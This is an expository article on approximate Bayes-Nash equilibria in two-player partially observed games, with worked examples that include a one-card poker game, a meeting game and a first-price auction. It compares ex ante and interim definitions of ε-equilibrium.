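# Approximate Bayes-Nash equilibria of two-player partially observed games: definitions and computation

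## Two-player games in which each player sees only part of the situation

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several people or firms decide. In a partially observed game, each player acts on information that the others lack. For example, a poker player sees her own cards, and a firm knows its own costs. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain on average, over all chance outcomes, by changing only their own strategy. In an approximate equilibrium, a player may still gain by such a change, but by no more than a small fixed amount, usually written ε (epsilon). Exact equilibria of large games often take too much computation to find, and most algorithms produce approximate ones.

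### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A two-player game needs at least a set of actions for each player and a utility for each player at every outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. When chance affects the outcome, a player compares options by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Game Theory* (Slantchev, 2009) sets utility equal to the money won in its coin and card games.

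In matching pennies, one of the smallest two-player games, each player puts down a coin. If both coins show the same side, player 1 pays player 2 a dollar; otherwise, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. General-sum games don't have this restriction. For instance, two firms in a price war can both lose.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected utility against a given strategy of the opponent. In matching pennies, if player 2 always shows heads, player 1's best response is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player would want to change after learning the other's strategy. None of the four combinations of heads and tails in matching pennies is an equilibrium, because the player who loses a dollar would have won one by showing the other side.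 If both players toss fair coins, however, neither can improve, because heads and tails each win half the time against a fair toss. A strategy that chooses at random according to a probability distribution is called a mixed strategy.

The definition of Bayes-Nash equilibrium covers only changes by one player at a time, so both players may prefer some other outcome that they could reach together. A game may also have several equilibria, and the definition does not specify which one to choose.

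In matching pennies, player 2 would win every time if she could see player 1's coin before choosing. If player 1 chooses first but keeps his coin covered, the game is the same as if both chose at once. As Slantchev points out, the order of moves in time is irrelevant when a player cannot observe the earlier move. A description of a game therefore has to state what each player can see when making each choice.

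### Play over several steps: the POSG

The general model for this is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. The situation changes from step to step under the influence of both players and of chance, and each player receives only private signals about it. A two-player POSG with a finite horizon consists of:

- a finite set of states $S$, where a state contains everything that matters for the rest of play;
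- an initial distribution $b_0$ over the states;
- finite sets of actions $A_1$ and $A_2$;
- finite sets of signals $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, with a probability $q(z_1, z_2 \mid s)$ for each pair of signals in each state;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ for the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- rewards $r_1(s, a_1, a_2)$ and $r_2(s, a_1, a_2)$;
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps.

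Both players know this whole list. Each player learns about the actual state, and about what the opponent has seen and done, only from their own signals.

Play begins when chance draws a state from $b_0$. At each step the players receive their signals and then choose actions simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine the rewards, and chance draws the next state from $p$. The game ends after $T$ steps, and each player's utility is the sum of that player's rewards.

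By step $t$, player $i$ has accumulated a history of signals and own actions,

$$h_{i,t} = (z_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, z_{i,2}, a_{i,2}, \ldots, a_{i,t-1}, z_{i,t}).$$

This history is the player's observation at step $t$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the player may have. It uses the whole history because old signals can still be informative. For example, a bridge player who remembers the bidding knows more than one who looks only at the last card. The model assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

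Published definitions differ in details. Hespanha and Prandini (2001), in *Nash Equilibria in Partial-Information Games on Markov Chains*, give each player a signal before the first action, as above. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, have signals follow actions, so players choose their first action without a signal. The difference is minor, since adding an opening step with no rewards converts the signal-first version into the other. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, add a public signal that both players see. The model is also called a partially observable Markov game, for example in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), which covers games that never end and gives later rewards less weight.

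These games are harder than fully observed ones because the opponent's past moves are hidden. A chess player can plan from the board alone, because the position contains all that matters for the future. Hespanha and Prandini observe that under partial information a player must often form hypotheses about the opponent's past moves as well as both players' future moves.

A single decision-maker with imperfect sensors can condense the history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and plan from that. With two players, player 1's belief about the state depends on what player 2 has probably been doing, which in turn depends on her policy and on signals he never saw. Her belief will generally differ from his, and neither player knows the other's. Bernstein and colleagues name this lack of a shared belief as the main obstacle to extending the one-player planning method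 to POSGs. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, write that even the zero-sum case has long been considered one of the hardest open problems in algorithmic game theory.

### One step: Bayesian games, types and the common prior

A POSG with a horizon of one step is a Bayesian game. The state is a pair $(t_1, t_2)$, and each player observes only his or her own half of it. This half is the player's type, the private information the player holds at the start. Each player chooses one action, and the utilities $u_i(t_1, t_2, a_1, a_2)$ may depend on both types and both actions. The initial distribution $p(t_1, t_2)$ over pairs of types is called the common prior. A policy is a function from types to actions.

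The model is decades older than the POSG and was invented for a different problem. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to analyse situations in which people do not fully know what game they are in. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, since these affect firm 2's price. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about firm 2's belief about firm 1's belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

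Harsanyi modeled players' uncertainty about the rules of a game by adding a lottery at the start. Game theorists call the source of chance events "nature" and treat it as an extra player that has no aims and moves according to fixed probabilities. In a game between two firms, for example, nature first draws each firm's costs and resources, and how much each firm learns about the other. Both firms know the probabilities, but each sees only the part of the result that concerns itself. The firms now know the rules completely but don't know everything about nature's move, just as a card player doesn't know an opponent's hand. Game theory could already handle this kind of uncertainty. In the standard vocabulary, the lottery turns incomplete information (about the rules) into imperfect information (about earlier moves).

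The regress disappears because every belief now follows from one distribution. A player who learns her type updates the common prior by Bayes' rule. For player 1,

$$p(t_2 \mid t_1) = \frac{p(t_1, t_2)}{\sum_{t_2'} p(t_1, t_2')}.$$

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, each player has type $a$ or $b$. The pairs $(a,a)$, $(a,b)$ and $(b,b)$ each have probability 1/3, and $(b,a)$ never occurs. A player 1 of type $a$ considers the two types of player 2 equally likely, while a player 1 of type $b$ is certain that player 2 has type $b$. Player 2 can make the same calculation and knows what each type of player 1 believes, and player 1 knows that she knows this. When types are independent, a player's own type gives no information about the other player's.

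A player's type can include more than costs. Harsanyi let it include the player's beliefs as well as preferences, and he showed that types can also represent uncertainty about which actions an opponent has available. To do this, one treats the uncertain action as available to every type, but assigns it a utility so low for the types that lack it that they would never choose it.

The common prior is still a real assumption, because private beliefs can come from a single lottery only if they are mutually consistent, and Harsanyi acknowledged that they need not be. The lottery's timing is also somewhat artificial, since it suggests that a firm exists before it has any particular costs. Harsanyi reports Reinhard Selten's alternative, in which every type is a separate player and the lottery picks which of them play. If player 1 has $k_1$ types and player 2 has $k_2$, the game has $k_1 + k_2$ players,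 each of whom knows his or her type from the outset. Selten's version also works when no common prior exists. The two versions are essentially equivalent for an ordinary Bayesian game, but they suggest judging a policy at different times, either before the types are drawn (ex ante) or after a player has seen her own type (interim).

### A card game small enough to solve by hand

Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* introduced a one-card version of poker that is now a standard example. The rules below follow Slantchev's account.

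Each player puts 1 dollar into a pot. Player 1 draws a card, which is red or black with equal chance, and looks at it without showing player 2. He then raises or folds. If he folds, the game ends and he shows the card. He takes the pot if it is red, and player 2 takes it if it is black. If he raises, he adds another dollar, and player 2 must meet or pass. If she passes, player 1 takes the pot whatever his card. If she meets, she also adds a dollar and he shows the card. Again, he takes the pot if it is red, and she takes it if it is black.

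Counting only what a player wins or loses beyond his or her own stake, the possible results are these:

| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Utility of player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | folds | (no move) | +1 |
| Red | raises | passes | +1 |
| Red | raises | meets | +2 |
| Black | folds | (no move) | −1 |
| Black | raises | passes | +1 |
| Black | raises | meets | −2 |

Player 2's utility is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum.

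A fold on red wins, which will surprise poker players. *Sample games*, the commentary on the games supplied with the game-solving software Gambit, notes this oddity. Under this rule, raising on red is never worse than folding and is better only when player 2 meets. A common variant, in Gambit's *User guide*, gives the pot to player 2 after any fold, which makes folding the winning card clearly a mistake. In both versions, the interesting decision is whether to raise on black, the losing card. Such a raise is a bluff. Player 1 wins 1 instead of losing 1 if player 2 passes, but loses 2 if she meets.

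As a POSG, the game takes two steps. The initial state is red or black with probability 1/2 each. At the first step, player 1's signal is the colour, player 2's signal carries no information, and only player 1's action has any effect. A fold settles the payment and leads to a state in which nothing more happens. A raise leads to one of two states, "red, raised" or "black, raised". At the second step, player 2 receives the same signal in both, so she must act without knowing the colour. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable situations an information set.

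The game also fits the one-step model. Player 2 has only one decision, and before making it she learns only that player 1 has raised. She therefore loses nothing by choosing at the start how to respond to a raise, and her choice has no effect if player 1 folds. This makes it a Bayesian game in which player 1 has two types, red and black, player 2 has a single type, and the common prior gives each colour probability 1/2.

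A policy must specify an action for every observation, so the number of policies is the product of the numbers of actions available at each. Player 1 has two observations with two actions at each, which makes four policies. With the action on red written first and the action on black second, they are:

- RR: raise on either card;
- RF: raise on red, fold on black;
- FR: fold on red, raise on black;
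- FF: fold on either card.

(Slantchev writes the action on black first, so his labels for the two middle policies are swapped.) The only observation that matters for player 2 is "player 1 has raised", so player 2 has two policies, meet (M) and pass (P).

Once both players have chosen a policy, the outcome depends only on the card. Under RF and M, for example, if the card is red, player 1 raises, player 2 meets, and player 1 wins 2. If the card is black, player 1 folds and loses 1.

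## Expected utility over mixed policies and the definition of the equilibrium

Red and black are equally likely, so RF against M gives player 1 an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. The same calculation for the other seven pairs of policies completes a table of player 1's expected utilities:

| Player 1's policy | Against M | Against P |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 0 | 1 |
| RF | 0.5 | 0 |
| FR | −0.5 | 1 |
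| FF | 0 | 0 |

Player 2's expected utilities are the negatives of these. The card does not appear in the table because the entries are averages over it. The table defines an ordinary game in which each player makes one choice, a policy. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the card game is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

### From two policies to one number

Every partially observed game with finitely many policies reduces to such a table, with two numbers in each cell if the game is general-sum. For a Bayesian game, the expected utility of player $i$ when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ is

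$$U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \sum_{t_1, t_2} p(t_1, t_2)\, u_i\big(t_1, t_2, \pi_1(t_1), \pi_2(t_2)\big).$$

The usual name for this average, found for example in Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), is the ex ante expected utility.

A POSG has more chance events to average over. If both policies are deterministic, chance decides only the initial state, the signals and the transitions. Given all of these, one can work out both players' histories, and therefore their actions, step by step. Let $\tau$ be one complete sequence of states and signals (from here on, a plain $t$ counts steps, while $t_1$ and $t_2$ are types). Its probability is

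$$P(\tau \mid \pi_1, \pi_2) = b_0(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(z_{1,t}, z_{2,t} \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t}), \qquad a_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}),$$

and the expected utility weights the total reward of each sequence by this probability:

$$U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi_1, \pi_2) \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t}).$$

The policies affect this number in two ways. They determine the rewards directly, and they change which states the game is likely to reach.

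The utility of a sequence does not have to be a sum of rewards from separate steps. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) models a contest between the defender of a computer network and an attacker. The defender earns a value for every computing job that finishes, but restoring a machine to an earlier state discards work, so her utility depends on the whole course of play. The rest of the construction stays the same because it requires only one number per player for each pair of policies.

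Their game is general-sum, since the defender loses what the attacker gains from each compromised machine but also earns the value of the finished jobs. A smaller general-sum example comes from a set of lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*. Two people each choose between two places, F and O. Player 1 wants to meet player 2 and prefers to do so at F. Player 2 is equally likely to want to meet him, preferably at O, or to want to avoid him, and only she knows which. The utilities, with player 1's first, are:

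| Places chosen (player 1, player 2) | If she wants to meet | If she wants to avoid him |
|---|---|---|
| F, F | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| F, O | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| O, F | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| O, O | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |

Suppose player 1 goes to F, and player 2 goes to F if she wants to meet him and to O if she doesn't. Player 1's expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and player 2's is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. If player 1 went to O instead, he would get only 0.5, and player 2 makes the better choice for each of her types. The two policies are therefore an exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

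### Averaging over two mixed strategies

The card game has no equilibrium of that kind, so any equilibrium must involve mixed strategies. If player 2 plays M, player 1 does best with RF. Player 2 then prefers P, which makes player 1 prefer to raise on black, and player 2 goes back to M.

Let $\sigma_1(\pi_1)$ be the probability with which player 1 draws the policy $\pi_1$, and define $\sigma_2(\pi_2)$ likewise for player 2. Both draw before play begins, and each then follows the chosen policy throughout. A mixed strategy in a Bayesian game is thus a probability distribution over functions, which Brown University's notes describe as a complicated object. Because the players draw independently, the pair $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ comes up with probability $\sigma_1(\pi_1)\,\sigma_2(\pi_2)$, and the expected utility of the two mixed strategies is

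$$U_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \sum_{\pi_1} \sum_{\pi_2} \sigma_1(\pi_1)\, \sigma_2(\pi_2)\, U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Now hold player 2's mixed strategy fixed and collect the terms for each policy of player 1:

$$U_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \sum_{\pi_1} \sigma_1(\pi_1)\, U_i(\pi_1, \sigma_2), \qquad U_i(\pi_1, \sigma_2) = \sum_{\pi_2} \sigma_2(\pi_2)\, U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The numbers $U_i(\pi_1, \sigma_2)$ do not depend on how player 1 mixes. Player 1's expected utility is therefore an average of fixed numbers weighted by his own probabilities, so it is linear in his mixed strategy. The same holds for player 2 when player 1's mixed strategy is fixed.

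This simple fact makes equilibrium possible to check. A player has infinitely many mixed strategies to switch to, but a weighted average is never larger than the largest number in it, so no mixture can beat the best single policy:

$$\max_{\sigma_1'} U_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) = \max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1, \sigma_2).$$

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) derives this equation from linearity. In the card game, the equation reduces the check to four comparisons for player 1 and two for player 2.

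Nash also concluded that, at an exact equilibrium, every policy a player uses with positive probability must be a best response. This follows because an average equals its largest member only if every member with positive weight is equally large. A player who mixes between two policies must therefore be indifferent between them, and this condition is usually the quickest way to find the mixing probabilities.

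### The exact equilibrium of the card game

Player 2 must use both M and P. If she always met, player 1's only best response would be RF, and she would then prefer to pass. If she always passed, player 1 would choose RR, FR or a mixture of the two, and she would then prefer to meet.

When player 2 meets with positive probability, FR is strictly worse than RR, and FF is strictly worse than RF, because FR and FF fold on red. That leaves RR and RF, and player 1 must use both, since player 2 would always meet against RR alone and always pass against RF alone.

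Let $x$ be the probability of RR and $y$ the probability of M. Player 2 is indifferent when meeting and passing cost her the same:

$$\underbrace{0 \cdot x + 0.5\,(1-x)}_{\text{M}} = \underbrace{1 \cdot x + 0 \cdot (1-x)}_{\text{P}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac13.$$

Player 1 is indifferent when

$$\underbrace{0 \cdot y + 1 \cdot (1-y)}_{\text{RR}} = \underbrace{0.5\,y + 0 \cdot (1-y)}_{\text{RF}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \tfrac23.$$

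Player 1 therefore plays RR with probability 1/3 and RF with probability 2/3, so he always raises on red and bluffs on a third of his black cards. Player 2 meets with probability 2/3 and passes with probability 1/3. RR and RF each give Player 1 an expected utility of 1/3, while FR and FF would each give him 0. By the argument above, this is the only equilibrium.

Each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent. Player 1 bluffs just often enough that player 2 gets the same expected utility from meeting a raise as from passing. She would meet every raise if he bluffed more often, and pass every time if he bluffed less.

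Player 1 wins about 33 cents per game on average, entirely because he sees the card. If he had to act without looking, he could choose only between RR and FF, and player 2 could keep his average winnings from rising above zero by always meeting.

In general-sum games, extra information can make a player worse off. *Bayesian Games* includes an example with two equally likely states. When neither player knows the state, the only equilibrium gives each a payoff of 4. When player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows that she has learned it, she has an action in each state that is better for her whatever player 1 does. Player 1 expects her to take it and switches to a safer action. In the new equilibrium, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. Player 2 loses because player 1 changes his strategy when he knows she is informed. If his strategy were fixed, the information could not hurt her, because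 she could ignore it.

### The inequality with epsilon

The deviation gain of player $i$ at a pair of mixed strategies is the difference between the utility of a best response and the utility that the player currently gets:

$$g_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The symbol $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the opponent's mixed strategy. A deviation gain is never negative, because at least one policy does as well as the average of the policies in use.

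A pair $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is an **ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium** (ε-BNE) if, for both players $i$ and every policy $\pi_i$ available to player $i$,

$$U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) - \epsilon.$$

This is the same as requiring that neither deviation gain exceeds ε. With ε = 0, the definition gives the exact equilibrium. Any pair of strategies satisfies the inequality for a large enough ε, so the useful figure is the smallest such ε, which is the larger of the two deviation gains.

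Suppose that in the card game player 1 mixes RR and RF with equal probability, and player 2 does the same with M and P. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, and player 1's expected utility is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.375. The alternatives are:

| A switch by | New policy | Player 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | RR | 0.5 |
| Player 1 | RF | 0.25 |
| Player 1 | FR | 0.25 |
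| Player 1 | FF | 0 |
| Player 2 | M | 0.25 |
| Player 2 | P | 0.5 |

Player 1's best response is RR, which raises his utility from 0.375 to 0.5. Player 2 wants player 1's utility to be low, so her best response is M, which lowers it from 0.375 to 0.25. Each player gains 0.125 by deviating, so the pair is an ε-BNE for every ε of at least 0.125.

Player 1 earns more here than the 1/3 he gets at the exact equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium is not necessarily worse for both players, and in a zero-sum game it cannot be, because one player's loss is the other's gain. Each player's gain from switching assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed. If both players switched at once, they would play RR against M, and player 1 would get 0 instead of the 0.5 he would get by switching alone.

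The value of ε is in the same units as utility. If the card players counted in cents, the deviation gains would be 12.5 with the same strategies. An ε therefore means little without the range of the utilities. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fixes the scale by requiring the reward at each step to lie between 0 and 1, so the total over $H$ steps lies between 0 and $H$. Because this range grows with $H$, an ε of 0.1 is a much stricter requirement in a game of 100 steps than in a game of one step.

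A small ε also does not guarantee that the strategies resemble those of an exact equilibrium. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat, 2024) uses an auction in which two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. Each bidder's type is her valuation of the item, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At the equilibrium, both bid half their valuations. Suppose that both bid 60 percent instead. A bidder with valuation $v$ who bids $b$ then wins with probability $b/0.6$ for $b \le 0.6$, so she expects to earn $(v-b)\,b/0.6$, which is largest at $b = v/2$. Averaged over all valuations, bidding half would earn her 0.1389, and bidding 60 percent earns her 0.1333. The deviation gain is 1/180, or about 0.0056. The bids are a fifth higher than at the equilibrium, but each bidder gives up only 4 percent of what a best response would earn.

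### What the inequality takes for granted

The alternatives in the inequality have to be whole policies. Rawat's version uses single actions, which is correct in the interim form of the definition, where the expected utilities are those of a bidder who already knows her valuation. If utility is averaged over all types, testing only single actions can accept pairs that are not equilibria. In the card game, for example, player 1's utility is 0 when he plays FF against M. The only other policy that uses one action throughout is RR, which also gives him 0 against M. Player 2 cannot gain either, because player 1 never raises. A test with single actions would therefore accept this pair as an exact equilibrium, although player 1 could gain 0.5 by switching to RF.

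The equilibrium also depends on which policies the definition allows. If it allows only policies with a short memory, a pair of policies can satisfy it even though one player could gain by switching to a policy with a longer memory. In *CyGym*, players should in principle act on beliefs about the whole network, but Lanier and Vorobeychik consider this intractable and use policies based on a finite history of observations. Any ε for their game therefore bounds only the gain from deviating to other policies of this kind.

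It is sometimes possible to bound how much a player could gain by deviating to a policy that the restriction excludes. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* proves such a bound for a class of games that never end. It defines a shortened game in which a truncation length $\ell$ limits how much history the players can use. Under the paper's assumptions, an exact equilibrium of the shortened game satisfies the ε inequality in the original game, for an ε that depends on $\ell$. The inequality covers all unilateral deviations, including those to policies with full memory, and the advantage of full memory shrinks to zero as $\ell$ grows.

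The common prior is also part of the definition. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) criticises Bayes-Nash equilibrium because it is risk-neutral and offers no guarantee if the distribution of types shifts. The card game illustrates the second criticism. Suppose only a quarter of the cards are red, and the players keep the strategies that were an exact equilibrium for an even deck. Player 1 now holds a black card three times out of four, so more of his raises are bluffs. Player 2 could gain 1/6 by always meeting, so the strategies are only a 1/6-BNE of the new game. To restore the equilibrium, player 1 would have to reduce his bluffing from a third of his black cards to a ninth.

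### A definition with one informed player

In *CyGym*, as in the card game, only one player has a private type. The attacker may hold a zero-day exploit, a way of breaking into a machine that the defender doesn't yet know about. A parameter $z$ describes this exploit, and both players know the distribution $D_z$ from which chance draws it. Lanier and Vorobeychik let the attacker's policy $\pi^\alpha(o, z)$ depend on his observations $o$ and on $z$, while the defender's policy $\pi^\beta(o)$ depends only on her observations. They treat every possible exploit as an available action but assign an infinite cost to those the attacker does not have. This is Harsanyi's method for handling uncertainty about which actions an opponent has.

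Their definition of an ε-BNE is the inequality above, with mixed strategies $\sigma^\alpha$ and $\sigma^\beta$ over the two sets of policies. The utilities that go into it are less clear. For a fixed pair of policies, the paper first gives the defender's ex ante utility as an average over $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_z}\big[U^\beta(\pi^\alpha, \pi^\beta; z)\big],$$

and leaves the attacker's utility as a function of $z$, because the attacker knows it. In the next section, where the players mix, the treatment is the other way round. To see this, let $V^i(z)$ be player $i$'s expected utility from the two mixed strategies when the exploit is $z$:

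$$V^i(z) = \sum_{\pi^\alpha} \sum_{\pi^\beta} \sigma^\alpha(\pi^\alpha)\, \sigma^\beta(\pi^\beta)\, U^i(\pi^\alpha, \pi^\beta; z), \qquad i \in \{\alpha, \beta\}.$$

The paper now sets the attacker's utility equal to the average of $V^\alpha(z)$ over $D_z$, but averages the defender's utility only over the policies. The defender's formula has $z$ on the left-hand side but nowhere on the right. The equilibrium inequality then uses $U^i(\sigma^i, \sigma^{-i})$ for both players, with no $z$ at all. A consistent version averages over $z$ for both:

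$$U^i(\sigma^i, \sigma^{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_z}\big[V^i(z)\big].$$

Lanier and Vorobeychik almost certainly intended this, since they call their results for the game with a zero-day exploit ex ante payoffs.

The difference would matter to anyone who took the printed formula literally and tested the defender's inequality separately for each $z$. In the card game, this would mean testing player 2's choice separately for each colour. At the exact equilibrium, her expected utilities are:

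| Card | M | P |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −2 | −1 |
| Black | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The uninformed player would rather pass (P) when the card is red and meet (M) when it is black. Averaged over the two colours, M and P are equally good, so her mixture is a best response. It is not a best response for either colour taken separately, because she could do better if she knew the card. Requiring a best response for each colour would mean requiring her to act as well as an informed player. Game theorists call this stricter requirement ex post equilibrium, but Brown University's notes give an example of a game that has no such equilibrium, and the card game has none either.

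### Why the players must draw independently

The product $\sigma_1(\pi_1)\,\sigma_2(\pi_2)$ is the correct probability of the pair $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ only if the two draws are independent. Nash and the *Game Theory* article on Encyclopedia.com both explicitly assume this. The assumption is part of the concept of a game in which the players neither communicate nor share a source of randomness.

Without independence, the two mixed strategies do not determine the expected utility. Suppose again that player 1 uses RR and RF half the time each, and player 2 uses M and P half the time each, but now a single coin toss decides both choices. If they play RR against P on heads and RF against M on tails, player 1's expected utility is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If they play RR against M on heads and RF against P on tails, it is 0. With independent draws it was 0.375, although each player's frequencies are the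 same in all three cases.

Correlated draws require a joint distribution $\mu(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ over pairs of policies. Cai and colleagues use the same formula for the largest deviation gain in independent and correlated play. When this gain is at most ε, $\mu$ is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if the players randomise independently, and an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if their choices may be correlated. The correlation can be pictured as a mediator who draws a pair of policies from $\mu$ and tells each player which one to follow. "Coarse" means that a player must decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium is a stricter condition because players may also change their actions after hearing it.

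The effect of replacing a joint plan with the separate mixed strategies taken from it depends on whether the game is zero-sum. In the meeting game from *Bayesian Games*, which is not zero-sum, suppose that player 2 certainly wants to meet. If the players toss one public coin and both go to F on heads and to O on tails, each gets an expected utility of 1.5. This plan is an exact correlated equilibrium, because a player who ignored the coin would miss the other half the time. If each player tossed a separate coin instead, they would often miss each other and each would get only 0.75. Player 1 could then gain 0.25 by always going to F, so the separate mixed strategies are not an exact Nash equilibrium.

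In a zero-sum game the damage is limited. When one adds the two players' deviation gains, the utility of the current joint plan cancels, because it enters once with each sign:

$$g_1 + g_2 = \max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1, \sigma_2) - \min_{\pi_2} U_1(\sigma_1, \pi_2).$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ describe how often each player uses each policy under the joint plan. The right-hand side depends only on these frequencies, so the sum of the two gains is the same whether or not the draws are connected. In the card game this sum is 0.25 in all three cases. If neither gain exceeds ε under the joint plan, the sum is at most 2ε. Neither gain can be negative when the draws are independent, so each is at most 2ε. The separate mixed strategies therefore form a 2ε-BNE.

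Real players may share a source of randomness, such as a public announcement that both hear. The definition covers this case if we treat the announcement as a signal in the game. Each player's policy then specifies what to do after every possible announcement, and the players still draw their policies independently.

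## What epsilon limits: gains on average, at each observation and for each policy

The ε of an ε-BNE limits how much a player can gain by changing policy, on average over all chance events. A player who sees a black card may care more about the possible gain with that card. A player who mixes policies may also want each policy in the mixture to be nearly optimal, not just the mixture as a whole. Game theorists have a separate condition for each of these, but don't agree on the names.

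### Gains for each type

Suppose player $i$ has type $t_i$ and considers an action $a$. The interim expected utility of $a$ is its average over the opponent's possible types and policies:

$$U_i(a, \sigma_{-i} \mid t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_{\pi_{-i}} \sigma_{-i}(\pi_{-i})\, u_i\big(t_i, t_{-i}, a, \pi_{-i}(t_{-i})\big).$$

Let $\sigma_i(a \mid t_i)$ be the probability that player $i$'s mixed strategy leads to action $a$ at this type. The interim deviation gain is

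$$g_i(t_i) = \max_{a} U_i(a, \sigma_{-i} \mid t_i) - \sum_a \sigma_i(a \mid t_i)\, U_i(a, \sigma_{-i} \mid t_i).$$

A pair of mixed strategies is an **interim ε-BNE** if $g_i(t_i) \le \epsilon$ for both players and every type that has positive probability. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) states explicitly that types of probability zero can do anything. The ε-BNE defined earlier, which averages over types, is the **ex ante** version.

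A policy chooses an action separately for each type, so the best policy takes the best action at every type. The ex ante gain is therefore the average of the interim gains:

$$g_i = \sum_{t_i} p(t_i)\, g_i(t_i).$$

If every interim gain is at most ε, their average is too, so every interim ε-BNE is also an ex ante ε-BNE. An ex ante ε-BNE need not be an interim ε-BNE. The ex ante gain is a sum of nonnegative terms, so $p(t_i)\, g_i(t_i) \le \epsilon$ for each type, and a type of probability $m$ may have an interim gain of up to $\epsilon/m$.

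In the card game, when player 1 mixes RR and RF equally and player 2 mixes M and P equally, each player has an ex ante gain of 0.125. On red, player 1 always raises, which earns him 1.5 on average. Folding would earn 1, so he cannot gain by switching. On black, raising earns −0.5 and folding earns −1. He does each half the time and gets −0.75, so his interim gain from always raising is 0.25. His average gain over the two colours is 0.125, and his gain on black is the largest that the bound allows, $0.125/0.5$.

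Player 2 has only one type, so her interim gain at the start is also 0.125. But she acts only after a raise, which happens with probability 3/4, and the card is then red with probability 2/3. Meeting earns her −2/3 and passing earns −1. Her equal mixture earns −5/6, so she could gain 1/6 by always meeting. The bound holds here too, since 3/4 of 1/6 is 0.125. In a game of several steps, a player can follow a policy until some observation and deviate only from then on. If play reaches the observation with probability $r$, an ex ante $\epsilon$ therefore allows a gain of up to $\epsilon/r$ from that point.

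The difference can be large when a type is rare. Suppose that only one card in 100 is black, player 1 plays RF, and player 2 always passes. Player 2 is right to pass, because player 1 raises only on red. Player 1 loses 1 on every black card, where a bluff would win him 1. His interim gain on black is therefore 2, half the distance between the best and worst results in the game, but his ex ante gain is only 0.02.

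The ex ante condition may be enough for someone who plays the same game thousands of times, but a bidder who already knows what an item is worth to her and will bid only once has more reason to want the interim one. In *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024) consider the interim condition more natural and closer to standard usage, and note that it gives an algorithm a stronger guarantee. They cannot apply one earlier approximation algorithm to their own setting because its guarantee is only ex ante.

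For exact equilibria of finite games the distinction disappears, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* reaches the same conclusion, although its proof wrongly treats the interim utilities as constants when it averages over types. If types are continuous, like a valuation between 0 and 1, an exact ex ante equilibrium may still leave gains on a set of types with total probability zero, as *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) notes.

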